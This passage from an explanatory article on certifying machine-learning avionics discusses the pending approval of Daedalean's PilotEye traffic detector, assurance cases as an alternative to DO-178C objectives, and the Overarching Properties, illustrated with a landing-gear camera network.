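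The leading candidate was a traffic detector from Daedalean, with one version for aeroplanes, called PilotEye, and one for helicopters. It looks for hazards such as birds, gliders and parachutes, and supplements existing traffic-avoidance equipment. The aviation news service AIN (2025) reported in June that both versions were to be certified to Level C and that the FAA and EASA had completed two of their four audits. In October 2025, the American pilots' association AOPA wrote that both authorities were still certifying PilotEye. Soudain later said that an AI-based traffic detector might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

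That approval does not appear to have been announced by early October 2026. EASA's paper for the September conference of aviation authorities describes its guidance, proposed rules and research, but names no approved product. The W-shaped process therefore has no publicly known approval at Level C to support it. The delay does not show that learning assurance has failed, since certification projects often run late and the authorities have not said what remains to be done.

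### An argument instead of a list

Some safety engineers would replace the fixed list of objectives with an assurance case, a structured argument for why the evidence supports a claim about a system. DO-178C also relies on an argument but leaves it implicit, so Holloway set out to make it explicit in his NASA paper. In an assurance case, the applicant writes the argument and the authority judges it.

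The committee behind ED-324 has drawn on the safety-case tradition. Its sources include AMLAS, which is the University of York's guidance on building safety cases for machine learning, and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles that requires a safety case.

The Overarching Properties are three general claims that such an argument could support. Engineers from industry and government developed them as a possible alternative to detailed standards such as DO-178C. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) discusses their use in airborne machine learning. The camera and network that check whether the landing gear is locked can illustrate all three.

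Intent means that the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want. The pilots want to know whether the wheels will hold, but the engineers might require the network to report "locked" only if the picture shows the lock pin in place. If a cracked pin can look normal from outside, this requirement is wrong, and a network that met it perfectly could still mislead the crew.

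Correctness means that the implementation does what the definition describes under foreseeable operating conditions. To show this, the team would present the network's error rate on independent pictures, reasons to believe that those pictures match the conditions in service, and a comparison of the trained and installed models. If the requirement allowed no errors, one misread picture would disprove correctness, so the engineers would have to write a tolerable error rate into the requirement and defend it as part of intent.

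Innocuity means that any part of the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect. In an ordinary program, such a part might be a leftover test routine. Nobody can pick out the unnecessary weights in a network, but engineers can restrict what the network can do. They can limit its output to one yes-or-no answer for each leg, and give it its own memory and a fixed share of the computer's time so that it cannot disturb other programs. Unintended behaviour could then appear only as a missing or wrong answer about a leg, which the correctness claim already covers. This works less well for a network that steers the aircraft, because its output can be wrong in many more ways.

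The three Overarching Properties closely match the argument for the original landing-gear warning, in which the requirements describe the right behaviour and the program does that and nothing else. They therefore keep much of the old paradigm and mainly change who decides which evidence is sufficient. The industry and the authorities decided this once for all applicants in DO-178C, whereas each applicant proposes its own answer in an assurance case, and process rigour becomes one kind of evidence among others.

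This freedom could help where a fixed list is too restrictive. The developers of the small collision-avoidance network could base their argument on a formal proof, even above Level C. The developers of a runway detector would have to state their assumption that the test images represent the conditions in service, and an evaluator could ask for evidence.

### Can evaluators judge arguments consistently?

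The main objection to assurance cases is that different evaluators may judge the same argument differently. Suppose the landing-gear team has 30,000 pictures from 40 flights. One evaluator may accept them because they cover every season, while another rejects them because they come from only two airports. DO-178C leaves less room for disagreement because it specifies which activities and records evaluators should look for.

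Small disagreements between evaluators add up in a long argument. If an argument depends on 20 independent judgements, and two evaluators have a 95% chance of agreeing on each, they will agree on all 20 only about 36% of the time. A manufacturer would have to pay for its evidence without being able to predict whether it would be enough, and competitors with similar products might receive different decisions. An authority would also need evaluators who understand statistics, neural networks and aircraft well enough to notice a missing counterargument.

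Supporters can reply that evaluators already use judgement under DO-178C, for instance when they decide whether a requirement is accurate or a review was thorough. Even if they agreed on each of the 71 objectives at Level A 99% of the time, they would agree on the whole list only about half the time. A written argument at least shows where they disagree. But evaluators have decades of shared practice in judging DO-178C objectives and none in judging arguments about training data.

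Templates could make the decisions more consistent. If the authorities agreed on a standard argument for traffic detectors, with the evidence required at each step, evaluators could judge each application against it. But the more detailed the template became, the more it would resemble a list of objectives. The FAA's issue papers are already a partial compromise, because the authority and the applicant agree in advance on what evidence will support approval of one product.

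An assurance case cannot make up for missing evidence. If a fully autonomous aircraft depended on one camera-based runway detector, the developers could state clearly that the detector meets the Level A limit, but they would have neither a proof nor enough test hours to support the claim.
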